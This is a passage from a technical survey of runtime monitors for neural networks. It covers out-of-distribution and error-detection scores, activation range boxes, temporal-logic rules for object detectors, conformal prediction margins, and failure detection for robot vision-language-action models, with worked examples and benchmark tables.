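| Random noise, variance 0.06 | 100 |
| Scattered black and white pixels | 100 |
| Deliberate attack, weakest | 65 |
| Deliberate attack, strongest | 100 |
| KITTI, another set of German street scenes | 100 |
| A2D2, Audi's driving dataset | 100 |

Even the weakest noise made PolyYolo miss many objects, though it still detected large ones, and the monitor almost never raised an alarm. But the monitor rejected every KITTI image, although these also show German streets from a car. A detector may work well with a different camera in a different city, so these alarms do not necessarily indicate errors.

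### Scores instead of verdicts

An ordinary box treats a vector just outside the range for one neuron the same as a vector far outside the range for every neuron. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring*, Yahiaoui and colleagues replace the yes-or-no answer with a score. One version counts the values outside their ranges, and another adds up how far outside they are. If the predicted class has several boxes, the vector gets the lowest of its scores. With class A's box from the two-neuron example, (0.55, 0.50) has a count of 1 and a distance of 0.03, while (0.20, 0.40) has a count of 2 and a distance of 0.15.

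The network may be unsure of the class, so they also average the scores over all classes, weighted by the softmax probabilities. For example, the vector (0.55, 0.50) has a count of 1 for A and 2 for B. If the network gives A 60% and B 40%, the average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. Averaging helped most with ImageNet, whose many classes are easy to confuse. On the full set of 1,000 classes, it raised the AUROC for clearly foreign images from 91.8% to 95.1%.

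For convolutional layers, the boxes record each channel's lowest and highest values and the share of positions where the channel is active. Yahiaoui and colleagues use only those shares to form the clusters, because clustering becomes unreliable when the vectors contain too many numbers. The number of clusters is the square root of the number of images in the class, so a class with 5,000 images gets 70 boxes.

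The table shows AUROC on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, for the averaged count and three of the published detectors it was compared with. The nearest-neighbour method measures the distance to stored training vectors, and SCALE adjusts the activations before the network computes its output.

| Training set and foreign images | Largest softmax | Nearest neighbours | SCALE | Box score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
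| CIFAR-10, clearly different | 90.7% | 93.0% | 86.4% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-100, clearly different | 77.8% | 82.4% | 81.4% | 88.7% |
| ImageNet, clearly different | 85.2% | 90.2% | 96.5% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10, similar | 88.0% | 90.6% | 84.8% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-100, similar | 80.3% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.0% |
| ImageNet, similar | 76.0% | 71.1% | 81.4% | 78.6% |

Boxes are now among the best methods for detecting clearly foreign images, and they don't require storing training vectors. The advantage mostly disappears for foreign images that resemble the training set, and on CIFAR-100 the largest softmax probability does slightly better. On ImageNet, a threshold that classifies 95% of one group correctly still misclassifies 66% of the other.

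Results for similar images were better with transformers. On ImageNet, the box score reached 82.3% with one vision transformer and 83.0% with another, compared with 80.1% and 79.0% for the best competing methods.

### One interval per neuron

*RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) drops both classes and clusters. It stores one interval per neuron, usually leaving out the lowest 1% and the highest 1% of the neuron's values on normal data, and scores an input by counting the neurons whose values fall outside their intervals. The method is similar to the object detector's monitor but does not assume that neuron values follow a bell curve.

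On 12 datasets of tables, such as sports statistics and weather records, even the weakest version had an average AUROC of 0.79. The best of 18 rival methods, an autoencoder, reached 0.76. RangeAD took about 2 milliseconds per test run, not counting the network's own computation, and the fastest rival took 3.7. It also did well on other data:

| Task | RangeAD | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Optical illusions among ordinary photographs | 0.995 | 0.999 |
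| Pictures of space among ordinary photographs | 0.963 | 0.676 |
| Gunshots among city sounds | 0.914 | 0.800 |

These comparisons have two weaknesses. The experiments compared RangeAD only with general anomaly detectors that run separately from the network, so they do not show whether it is better than boxes, Gaussian intervals or a softmax threshold. Some of the ordinary photographs also came from ImageNet's training set, on which the network had been trained.

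Hinkamp and colleagues also found that intervals from an untrained network, with random weights, outperformed almost all the competing methods on the tables. Training improved the results further, but much of the method's success evidently does not depend on what the network has learned. Another experiment supports leaving out extreme values. The AUROC was almost 0.80 without them, but at most 0.76 when the limits were set at or beyond the lowest and highest recorded values.

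### Damaged weights

Ranges can also reveal a fault in the network itself. A computer stores each weight as a string of bits, and a single flipped bit can turn a normal weight into a very large one. The activations that depend on it may then leave their usual range. *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) implements a monitor for such faults in hardware, where it keeps working even if an attacker takes over the software.

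The monitor uses only eight numbers for each image, including the average brightness, the largest activation in one layer and the largest softmax probability. Each number has a separate range for each predicted class, and the monitor raises an alarm if any number falls outside its range. To keep the total false alarm rate at about α, each of the d ranges excludes a fraction α/(2d) of the values at each end. With α = 1% and d = 8, that is about 0.06% at each end.

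In tests on CIFAR-10, the monitor reliably detected damaged weights that lowered the network's accuracy, provided it could observe several images in a row. It mostly ignored damage that didn't change the answers, which is useful where restoring the network takes a lot of resources, such as on a satellite. But at a false alarm rate of 1%, the eight numbers were not enough to recognize most foreign images or deliberate attacks.

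## Scoring outputs and internal features for unfamiliarity

The simplest score a monitor can use is the largest softmax probability, but it can be misleading. Cheng and colleagues showed 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits, and for about 4,000 of them the network gave some digit a probability above 0.95.

One cause is that the softmax function only compares the class scores with one another. Suppose an image of a shirt gets a score of 6 for the digit 8 and 0 for each of the other nine digits. Softmax then gives the 8 a probability of 98%, even if real 8s usually score 12.

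### Temperature scaling and ODIN

Temperature scaling divides every score by a constant T, called the temperature, before applying the softmax function:

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₖ/T))

With T = 1, this is the ordinary softmax. If a real 8 scores 12 and the other digits score 0, the 8 gets 99.99%, close to the shirt's 98%. With T = 3, the 8 gets 86% and the shirt 45%. In Cheng and colleagues' demonstration, a temperature of 3 and a threshold of 0.6 removed many of the clothing pictures with little effect on the digits.

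In this example a threshold of 99% would have separated the two images without any scaling. Temperature changes the order of two images only when their lower scores follow different patterns. At T = 1 the largest probability depends mostly on the closest rival. At a high temperature it is approximately

(1/k) × (1 + (largest score − average score)/T)

so it measures the lead over the average class instead. For example, scores of 6, 0 and 0 give a higher top probability than 6, 1 and −6 at T = 1, but a lower one at T = 3.

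ODIN, a method by Liang, Li and Srikant, combines temperature scaling with a small change to the input. It calculates how the largest probability p would respond to each input number and moves each number by a small amount ε in the direction that raises p:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∂ log p / ∂x)

The network then processes x′, and the new largest probability is the score. An attacker would change the image in the opposite direction, to make the network less sure of its answer. ODIN works because the change tends to raise the score more for familiar images than for foreign ones. It needs a gradient calculation and a second run of the network for every image, and this added computation matters in a car that processes ten frames a second.

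### The energy score

Scores of 10, 5 and 4 give exactly the same softmax probabilities as 6, 1 and 0, because only the differences count. The energy score keeps the overall level:

E(x) = T · log(exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₖ/T))

With T = 1, these two images have energy scores of 10.01 and 6.01. In this form, a high value means a familiar input, though some papers reverse the sign. The energy score is usually close to the largest raw score, which some monitors use directly.

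Training doesn't guarantee that foreign images get a low energy score. The usual training objective depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it doesn't directly keep the overall level of the raw scores low on images the network never sees. Experiments are needed to show whether the energy score helps. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) points out that the largest raw score and the largest softmax probability often perform similarly on CIFAR-10, while the raw score can do much better on ImageNet, which has many more classes.

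ReAct caps the activations in the last hidden layer at a fixed limit before the network computes its class scores. With a limit of 2, an activation of 9 becomes 2. This helps when a foreign image produces a few extreme activations that would otherwise raise the energy score.

An ensemble averages the probabilities from several separately trained networks. If one network is 99% sure of a car and another is 99% sure of a truck, the average is close to 50% for each, so the monitor can raise an alarm even though both networks were confident. However, five networks take about five times as much computation as one.

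### Distances between activation vectors

Other scores measure how far an input's activation vector lies from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for neurons that usually rise and fall together. For a class with the average vector μ, the squared distance of a new vector v is

d² = (v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ)

where Σ, the covariance matrix, records how much each neuron varies and how strongly each pair varies together. The monitor computes this for every class and keeps the smallest result.

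Suppose two neurons both have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. If a and b are their deviations from the average, the formula becomes

d² = (a² − 2 × 0.9ab + b²) / (1 − 0.9²)

The vector (6.5, 6.5) has a distance of about 1.5. The vector (6.5, 3.5) has a distance of 6.7, although each of its values is also one and a half standard deviations from its average. The second vector is unusual only because one neuron is high while the other is low, so a monitor with a separate interval for each neuron would accept both vectors.

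The method was unreliable on ImageNet at first, but rescaling the activation vectors solved much of the problem, according to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier. In their ImageNet tests, the rescaled version was the best score in 34% of cases, compared with 6% for the original.

Like a single box, the Mahalanobis distance does not account for separate groups within a class. If a neuron's values on the training images are 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 8.8, 9.0 and 9.2, their average is 5. A new value of 5 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero even though no training image came near it. The nearest-neighbour score avoids this problem by measuring the distance to the closest stored vector, which is 3.8 in this example. Many versions use the distance to a later neighbour, such as the fiftieth closest vector, so that one odd training image has little influence. However, the method needs a lot of storage. ResNet-50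 has 2,048 values in its last hidden layer, so the vectors for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images take up about 10 gigabytes at ordinary precision.

### Predicting missed objects from early layers

Developers who have labelled examples of a network's mistakes can train a second network to predict new mistakes from the first network's activations. Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues did this in *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) for detectors that find cars, cyclists and pedestrians in lidar data. They ran each detector on labelled driving data and marked a frame as an error if the detector missed at least one object. A predicted box counted as a match only if its overlap with the true box made up more than 70% of the space the two covered together. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, to recognize error frames from the detector's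 activations.

Earlier monitors for camera images mostly read the last layer of the detector's main network. Lidar produces scattered points with a lot of empty space between them, and far less than 1% of the activations in that last layer were above zero. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore tried earlier layers, which keep more spatial detail. They tested the PointPillars detector on KITTI and the CenterPoint detector on NuScenes, another driving dataset. The times are for the monitor alone, on a desktop graphics card:

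| What the monitor reads | AUROC, KITTI | AUROC, NuScenes | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processed lidar points | 84.2% | 92.0% | 11.47 ms |
| Middle layer | 83.7% | 93.3% | 2.01 ms |
| Last layer | 80.4% | 89.2% | 1.80 ms |
| All three, at reduced resolution | 83.1% | 92.9% | 1.95 ms |

The middle layer is clearly better than the last one and takes only 0.2 milliseconds longer. On NuScenes, the monitor that combined all three caught 86% of the error frames with a false alarm rate of 13.5%. These results may partly reflect how crowded a scene is. The detector is more likely to miss at least one object when a frame contains thirty of them, so a monitor could do fairly well just by recognizing crowded scenes.

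The follow-up *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) uses a label closer to what matters for the car. It counts only road users up to 50 metres ahead and within 5.5 metres to either side, and treats a detection within 3 metres as a match. The monitor reduces each channel to five numbers, such as its average and maximum, and combines the last four frames. Its AUROC was 70.4%, compared with 68.6% for a version that used only the current frame. When set to catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, it also raised an alarm on 76% of the frames without one. These results can't be compared directly with the 2024 figures because the labels differ, but a monitor with that many false alarms can't be used alone to decide when a car should brake.

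Early layers again did better than later ones. The detector's own confidence did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 43.6%, probably because error frames contain more objects and so are more likely to include one that the detector detects with high confidence. The monitor adds little delay. Computing the five numbers per channel takes less than a millisecond on a graphics card, and the part that reads the four frames takes 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

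### Spectral analysis of activations

*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, 2026) uses changes in activations from layer to layer to detect a classifier's errors. The monitor records activations at five points in a ResNet-50 classifier. It treats the activations at each point as a signal, like a sound recording, and measures how much of the signal lies at each frequency. It adds wavelet features, which describe patterns at several scales, and statistics such as the average and variance, for a total of 112 numbers per point. A small recurrent network reads the five sets of numbers in order and estimates the probability that the classifier is wrong. Its training examples include ordinary mistakes, rotated and noisy images, and deliberate attacks.

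On ordinary CIFAR-10 mistakes, the monitor's AUROC averaged 79.0% over three training runs that differed only in their random starting values. The individual runs reached 90.9%, 50.0% and 96.2%, so one of the three monitors was no better than guessing. The monitor adds 1.3 million weights, about 5% as many as the classifier has, and does not need a second run of the classifier.

Even the good runs are open to doubt. The paper takes both training and test mistakes from the validation set, so the monitor may have seen some of the test images before. The largest softmax probability scored only 50.5% in this experiment, although Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that such scores detected ordinary mistakes best. The Mahalanobis distance scored 32.7%, so reversing its alarm would have beaten all the other standard methods tested. The evidence for the frequency analysis is also weak. Wrong answers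 showed only 1.9% more change in frequency between layers than right ones, and removing the main frequency measurement raised the AUROC from 90.9% to 95.8%.

### Which score works best

No score wins everywhere. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 of them on classifiers trained on four sets of small images. They sorted the foreign images into near, middle and far by their distance from the training images in the features of CLIP, a separate model trained on pictures and captions. These were the most successful types of score:

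| Task | Convolutional network (VGG-13) | Fine-tuned vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on ordinary images | Softmax-based scores | Softmax-based scores |
| Near foreign images | Energy, largest raw score | No clear winner |
| Middle | Energy, closeness to class averages or boundaries | Reconstruction error |
| Far | Closeness to class averages, boundaries or neighbours | Parts of the vector outside the usual directions |

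Reconstruction error, in this case, measures how badly a few typical directions of the training vectors can reproduce a new one.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the differences to how tightly each class clusters in the last hidden layer. In VGG-13, the vectors of a class lie close together and line up with the output weights, so the distance to the class average is informative. The transformer's classes are less compact. They used eight measurements of this geometry to predict a shortlist of good scores for a different convolutional network, ResNet-18, without using any foreign images. The best score on the shortlist came closer to the best of all 22 than any fixed choice did, reducing the average gap by 55% to 80%.

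That result has limited practical use because the shortlist contained about eight of the 22 scores, and the comparison assumes that engineers then pick the best of them. The shortlist beat random shortlists of the same length on ResNet-18, but did only about as well as them on ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers.

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) used OpenOOD to study how training methods affect the scores. They tested 21 scores on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods, using eight sets of foreign images. Average AUROC rose with classifier accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, and then fell slightly. Some modern training methods improve accuracy by blending images, which also makes familiar and foreign images harder to tell apart. ReAct and SCALE performed much worse under such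 methods, while some other scores hardly changed.

SCALE's performance also varied by dataset in Yahiaoui and colleagues' comparison, where it was strong on ImageNet and weak on CIFAR-10. A team that picks a score from a published ranking therefore has little reason to expect the same result on its own network.

OpenOOD may also make the task look easier than it is for specialized networks. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studied classifiers trained on a single kind of image, where a new class looks much like the known ones. At the usual 95% setting, a Mahalanobis monitor using features from a separate, more general network had an error rate of 1.09% on images from other domains and 81.21% on new classes from the same domain.

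### When detection can be learned at all

A mathematical result suggests that the search for a universal score can't succeed. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, consider an algorithm A that receives n familiar examples, called S, and no foreign ones. Let R(h) be the average cost of a detector's errors, including wrong classifications of familiar inputs. Detection is learnable if

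average of R(A(S)) − lowest possible R(h) ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows

for every pair of familiar and foreign distributions in a stated collection, and whatever share of the inputs is foreign. The lowest possible value is over all the detectors that the algorithm can choose from.

Fang and colleagues prove that this is impossible if the collection includes every pair of distributions. A small example shows why overlap is a problem. Suppose half of the familiar images and all of the foreign ones are the same grey blur, and let α be the share of images that are foreign when the network is in use. A monitor that accepts the blur is wrong on a share α of all images, and one that rejects it is wrong on (1 − α)/2. Accepting is therefore better when α is below one third, and rejecting is better when it is above. The training images are all familiar, so even a larger set of them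 would contain no information about α.

The problem can remain even if familiar and foreign inputs never overlap. A finite training set leaves gaps, and an input in a gap could belong to either group. Fang and colleagues prove that, for fully connected networks, including monitors that use softmax, temperature scaling or energy, detection is learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so a guarantee that holds only once the training set is large enough has little practical value.

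The best reply is that engineers don't need a monitor for every conceivable distribution. Fang and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, detection is learnable if every foreign input lies at least some fixed distance from all familiar ones, and that the nearest-neighbour method then works. With enough training images, almost every new image of a familiar kind has a stored neighbour within that distance, and no foreign image does. This fits the benchmark results, where foreign images that clearly differ from the familiar ones are much easier to detect than similar ones. Fang and colleagues leave open whether detection is learnable for similar images.

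Developers can also give the algorithm foreign examples, a case the theorem excludes. Hodge and colleagues report that detectors trained on labelled examples of both familiar and foreign inputs tend to do better, but these detectors need complete and accurate labels.

### Whether the scores answer the right question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither a classifier's internal features nor its outputs show whether an input comes from a different distribution. A classifier learns only the features it needs to separate its own classes. Distances between its activation vectors show whether an input is unusual in those features, and softmax probabilities show how uncertain the classifier is about the label.

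Li and colleagues trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and its activation vectors for the two animals almost completely overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance.

A network's uncertainty is an unreliable sign that an image is unfamiliar. Some ImageNet pictures show several objects, so the network is rightly unsure which label to give. Scores based on uncertainty separated these pictures from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. Networks can also give confident answers for unfamiliar images. Across 14 ImageNet models, a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

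To estimate how much a better score could help, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of both familiar and foreign images, although a real monitor would not have the foreign ones. For a large transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, this classifier still fell more than five percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on foreign images that resembled ImageNet. Ordinary scores did worse, largely because they give weight to directions in the activations that don't help tell the two kinds of image apart. Using only the helpful directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average, but the best directions were different for each set of foreign images.

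Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which seems too strong. Their classifier is linear and reads only the last hidden layer, so a non-linear classifier or one that reads earlier layers might find more. The lidar monitors did find more information about errors in earlier layers. Faulty benchmarks can also make scores look worse than they are. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose foreign images included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%.

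A more practical reply is that label uncertainty is relevant to catching wrong answers, which may be why softmax-based scores did best on ordinary mistakes. But it doesn't help when the network confidently calls a dog a cat.

More data does not necessarily help an ensemble either. As the familiar training data grow, the ensemble's networks tend to agree more, even on unfamiliar inputs, so their disagreement becomes less useful as a warning. Li and colleagues found that pretraining on many classes generally helps but does not solve the problem.

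The most direct remedy is to train the network with an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with a network that recognized keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but it often failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. For a car, developers would have to collect examples that resemble the unfamiliar objects it will meet on the road.

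## Checking outputs and actions over time

Most of the monitors described so far assess each input on its own. A monitor can also check whether the network's outputs stay consistent from one video frame to the next. This check needs no access to the activations, and it can reveal mistakes that the network makes with high confidence.

### Model assertions

Programmers have long written checks that raise an error when a value in their software makes no sense. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to neural networks. A model assertion is a short function that takes a network's recent inputs and outputs and returns a number, which is 0 if nothing looks wrong.

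One assertion checks for objects that flicker. It triggers if an object switches between present and absent more than once within T seconds, where the developer chooses T. With T = 1, a car that drives into view and stays there doesn't trigger the assertion, because it switches only once. If a car vanishes for a single frame and returns, it switches twice within a fraction of a second and the assertion triggers. Another assertion triggers when three vehicles overlap heavily, and another when a heart-rhythm classifier changes its diagnosis and changes back within 30 seconds.

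Kang and colleagues wrote six assertions, none longer than 60 lines of code, and checked 50 alarms from each by hand. Depending on the assertion, 88% to 100% of these alarms pointed to a real mistake by the network. In traffic video, some of the mistakes had higher confidence than about 94% of all detected boxes, so a confidence threshold would have missed them.

These percentages measure the share of alarms that were right, not the share of mistakes that the assertions caught. An assertion detects only the kind of mistake that a developer has thought of. The flicker check also needs a high enough frame rate, so Kang and colleagues did not use it on a driving dataset with two frames a second.

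### Positions and sizes from training labels

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions*, derive some of their rules from the training labels. They divide the image into regions (54 for the KITTI street scenes). For each class, a dictionary lists the regions where labelled objects appeared and the range of their sizes in each region, which makes it a box monitor for outputs instead of activations.

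An entry can also cover several frames in a row. In one of the paper's examples, the cars that moved from region 3 to region 6 had sizes of 2.7 to 2.8 before the move and 2.9 to 3.0 after it. If the network detects a car that makes the same move with sizes of 2.8 and 3.2, the monitor raises an alarm for abnormal size. If the network detects a truck moving from region 2 to region 4, which no truck did in training, the monitor raises an alarm for abnormal location. It also raises an alarm when an object disappears anywhere except at the sides of the image.

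Another check looks for objects whose class changes between frames. Ordinary tracking software links only objects of the same class, so if the network classifies a car as a van in the next frame, the software reports that a car has vanished and a van has appeared. Chen and colleagues link objects without using their classes, then compare the classes of the linked objects.

To test the monitor, the researchers inserted errors into correct labels. The monitor found 27 of 34 wrong locations, 47 of 50 wrong sizes, 109 of 112 lost objects and all 180 changes of class. It also raised 23 false alarms. The researchers then ran it on the output of a real detector in five driving scenes and checked the alarms by hand. Of 786 alarms, 685 were correct. Most of the alarms were for lost objects, and only four were for wrong locations. They did not count the errors that the monitor missed in these scenes.

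The location check can raise an alarm about a real pedestrian. In the paper's opening example, the monitor flags a detected pedestrian because no pedestrian appeared in that region in the training data. A car particularly needs to notice people in unexpected places, so it would be dangerous to ignore a detection because of such an alarm.

### Rules in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, describe a tool that checks rules in such a language against the output of an object detector, frame by frame. One of their rules, in words, is:

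If the network detects an object with confidence above 0.8 and the object is not near the edge of the image, the network must have detected the same object in the previous frame with confidence above 0.7.

In simplified symbols, let pₜ(o) be the confidence for object o in frame t, or 0 if the network does not detect it, and let mₜ(o) mean that the object is away from the edges. The rule is then

for every object o and every frame t after the first: (pₜ(o) > 0.8 ∧ mₜ(o)) ⇒ pₜ₋₁(o) > 0.7

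where ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "implies". Suppose a pedestrian is in the middle of the picture for five frames, and the network misses the pedestrian in the third:

| Frame | Confidence | Does the condition apply? | Previous confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | No previous frame | – | No check |
| 2 | 0.85 | Yes | 0.90 | Rule holds |
| 3 | 0 | No | 0.85 | Rule holds |
| 4 | 0.88 | Yes | 0 | Alarm |
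| 5 | 0.91 | Yes | 0.88 | Rule holds |

The alarm comes in frame 4, when the network has already found the pedestrian again. The rule holds in frame 3 because it applies only to objects the network currently detects. If the network never detected the pedestrian again, there would be no alarm. A developer could add the reverse rule, that an object detected confidently in the last frame must still be detected in this one. This rule would raise an alarm in frame 3, but it would also raise a false one whenever a pedestrian walks behind a parked van. The original rule also raises a false alarm when the pedestrian steps out from behind the van and the network immediately recognizes them.

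Another rule in *PerceMon* requires an object's box to overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30% of its area, which catches sudden jumps. The paper's experiments, in the CARLA driving simulator, measured only computing time, not how many detection errors the rules catch. The original rule took about 7 microseconds per frame with two objects and 540 with ten. The time grows exponentially with the number of objects that a single rule refers to.

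### Forecasts with a calibrated margin

A monitor can give an earlier warning if it forecasts what the system will do next. A forecast can be wrong, so the monitor also needs a safety margin. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) calculates this margin with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a predictor's past errors to bound its next error.

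One of their examples is a simulated F-16 fighter that must stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. Let ρ be the lowest altitude it actually reaches in that time, minus 750. The rule is broken if ρ is negative. A recurrent network reads the altitudes so far and predicts the next ones, which gives a forecast ρ̂. The error that matters is

r = ρ̂ − ρ

because a positive r means that the forecast was too optimistic. Lindemann and colleagues calculated r for K calibration runs that they had not used to train the forecaster. They sorted the results and chose the margin C as follows:

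C = the p-th smallest r, where p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

Here δ is the accepted probability of an error larger than C. With 5,680 calibration runs and δ = 0.05, C is the 5,397th smallest error. The monitor raises an alarm unless ρ̂ is greater than C.

Suppose C is 40 metres. If the aircraft's forecast minimum altitude is 810 metres, ρ̂ is 60 and there is no alarm. If the forecast minimum is 780 metres, ρ̂ is 30 and the alarm sounds, even though the aircraft will probably stay above the limit.

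The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ρ ≥ ρ̂ − C

The guarantee holds however poor the forecaster is, as long as the new run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs and is independent of them. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among all 5,681 errors, so the chance that it is among the lowest 5,397 is about 95%. In the test, 96 of 100 new runs had errors within the margin, and no run that the monitor accepted went below 750 metres.

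The guarantee is that at most 5% of all runs are both accepted and unsafe, but the share could be much higher among a rare type of flight. The guarantee covers only one check at a fixed moment, and a monitor that repeats the check a hundred times a second has many more chances to be wrong. It also does not limit false alarms. A poor forecaster produces a large C, and the alarm may go off almost all the time.

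Lindemann and colleagues also describe a version that puts a margin around the predicted state at each future step, which can show which part of a rule might be violated. It divides δ among the steps, so for 200 steps it needs at least 3,999 calibration runs to produce a finite margin, compared with 19 for the simpler version. For a simulated car in CARLA, they had only 200 calibration runs, so they used the simpler version.

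### Calibration runs that no longer match

A shift in the data breaks the assumption that new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. If gusts are stronger than during calibration, large errors become more common, and C is too small.

In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with simulated F-16 altitudes. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 feet to the calibration runs and 3.5 feet to the test runs. The ordinary margin then covered fewer than the intended 80% of test runs.

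They correct for this by assuming that the shift, measured for example by the distance d(P, Q) from the earlier bound on test error, is no larger than some ε. The monitor then takes its margin from higher in the ranking, at roughly 1 − δ + ε instead of 1 − δ. In this experiment δ was 0.2 and ε was 0.142, so the margin moved from about the 80th percentile of the errors to the 94th, and coverage reached the target.

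This works only for small shifts. If ε is at least as large as δ, no finite margin is enough, so a monitor with a 95% target can tolerate only distances below 0.05. Developers must also know ε, which is difficult without data from the new conditions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, instead give more weight to calibration runs that resemble those seen in use, but this also requires some deployment data.

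### Failures during robot tasks

A vision-language-action model controls a robot by producing its next movement from camera images, the robot's current state and a written instruction such as "Place the carrot in the bowl". The model can fail partway through a task, for example when the robot grasps the carrot correctly but then drops it beside the bowl. No simple rule about altitude or overlapping boxes covers all such failures, so many monitors learn from recorded attempts.

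These monitors often read the model's action embedding, a vector of activations from which the model computes the robot's next movement. Developers let the robot attempt many tasks and store the embeddings at each step. They label each whole attempt as a success or a failure, because marking the exact moment of each failure would take much more work.

*SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on such data, with the outcome of the whole attempt as the label for every step. This means that the successful grasp of the carrot counts as part of a failure. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, try to find the relevant steps automatically. Their monitor is a small recurrent network that gives each step t a failure score sₜ between 0 and 1. Training minimizes two penalties:

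penalty between attempts = max(0, m₁ − highest score in the failed attempt + highest score in the successful one)

penalty within a failed attempt = max(0, m₂ − average score from the onset on + average score before it)

The onset is the step at which the score rises most. The margins m₁ and m₂ set how large the gaps should be. Suppose a failed attempt has scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8, and the highest score in a successful attempt is 0.3. With m₁ = 1, the penalty between attempts is 1 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5, so training pushes the two peaks further apart. The onset in the failed attempt is the fourth step. The average score is 0.13 before the onset and 0.75 from then on. This gap of 0.62 is larger than m₂ = 0.2, so the other penalty is zero.

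The alarm threshold varies over the course of the task. Park and colleagues calculate it by conformal prediction from the scores of successful attempts. They use the method to limit false alarms, whereas Lindemann and colleagues use it to limit missed violations. The reported results average over settings that allow an alarm on 15%, 20% or 25% of successful attempts, which would often interrupt a household robot.

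The experiments used two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO-10 and VLABench, with ten tasks each, and a real robot arm with eight tasks involving cubes or kitchen objects. Park and colleagues kept some tasks out of training and compared their monitor with twelve others, including the Mahalanobis distance and methods that sample several actions and measure how much they differ. The table shows balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes without an alarm. Guessing would score 50%. The version of SAFE in the table adds up its scores over time.

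| Model and tasks | SAFE, known tasks | Hide-and-Seek, known tasks | SAFE, new tasks | Hide-and-Seek, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 82.3% | 85.2% | 77.5% | 83.4% |
| π₀, LIBERO-10 | 87.0% | 88.5% | 80.1% | 89.2% |
| π₀.₅, VLABench | 78.8% | 85.6% | 64.1% | 71.3% |
| π₀.₅, real cubes | 99.2% | 96.6% | 79.7% | 91.4% |
| π₀.₅, real kitchen objects | 78.4% | 96.8% | 87.8% | 97.2% |

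Hide-and-Seek's advantage is mostly larger on new tasks. With OpenVLA, the Mahalanobis distance scored 67.0% on known tasks but 51.3% on new ones, where it was almost useless. However, a nearest-neighbour method scored 70.4% on the new VLABench tasks, about the same as Hide-and-Seek. The real-robot tests were also small, with 36 to 40 attempts in each group.

Park and colleagues also used a general vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to judge from the video whether the robot was failing. It had a balanced accuracy of 71.2% and took 2.3 seconds per step, while Hide-and-Seek had a balanced accuracy of 84.3% and took about a thousandth of a second per step.

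To measure how early the warnings came, the researchers had GPT-5.2 mark the start of each failure in the recorded videos. Four human raters agreed with 90.7% of a sample of these judgments. On LIBERO-10, the average alarm came before the marked start by 2% to 8% of the attempt's length, which would be about one to five seconds in a one-minute task. The version of SAFE in the table was late in three of the four comparisons, in one case by 27% of the attempt's length.

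These averages include only the failures that each monitor caught. They may also overstate how early the monitors warn of failure, because a chance alarm early in an attempt counts as an early warning if the robot later fails. Some of the lead time is probably due to such alarms, since so many false alarms were allowed on successful attempts.

The limit on false alarms also depends on new attempts resembling the calibration attempts. For new tasks, Park and colleagues had to calibrate the threshold on known tasks, and they acknowledge that the guarantee therefore holds only approximately. They add that the action embedding may not reveal failures of perception, such as mistaking one object for another.

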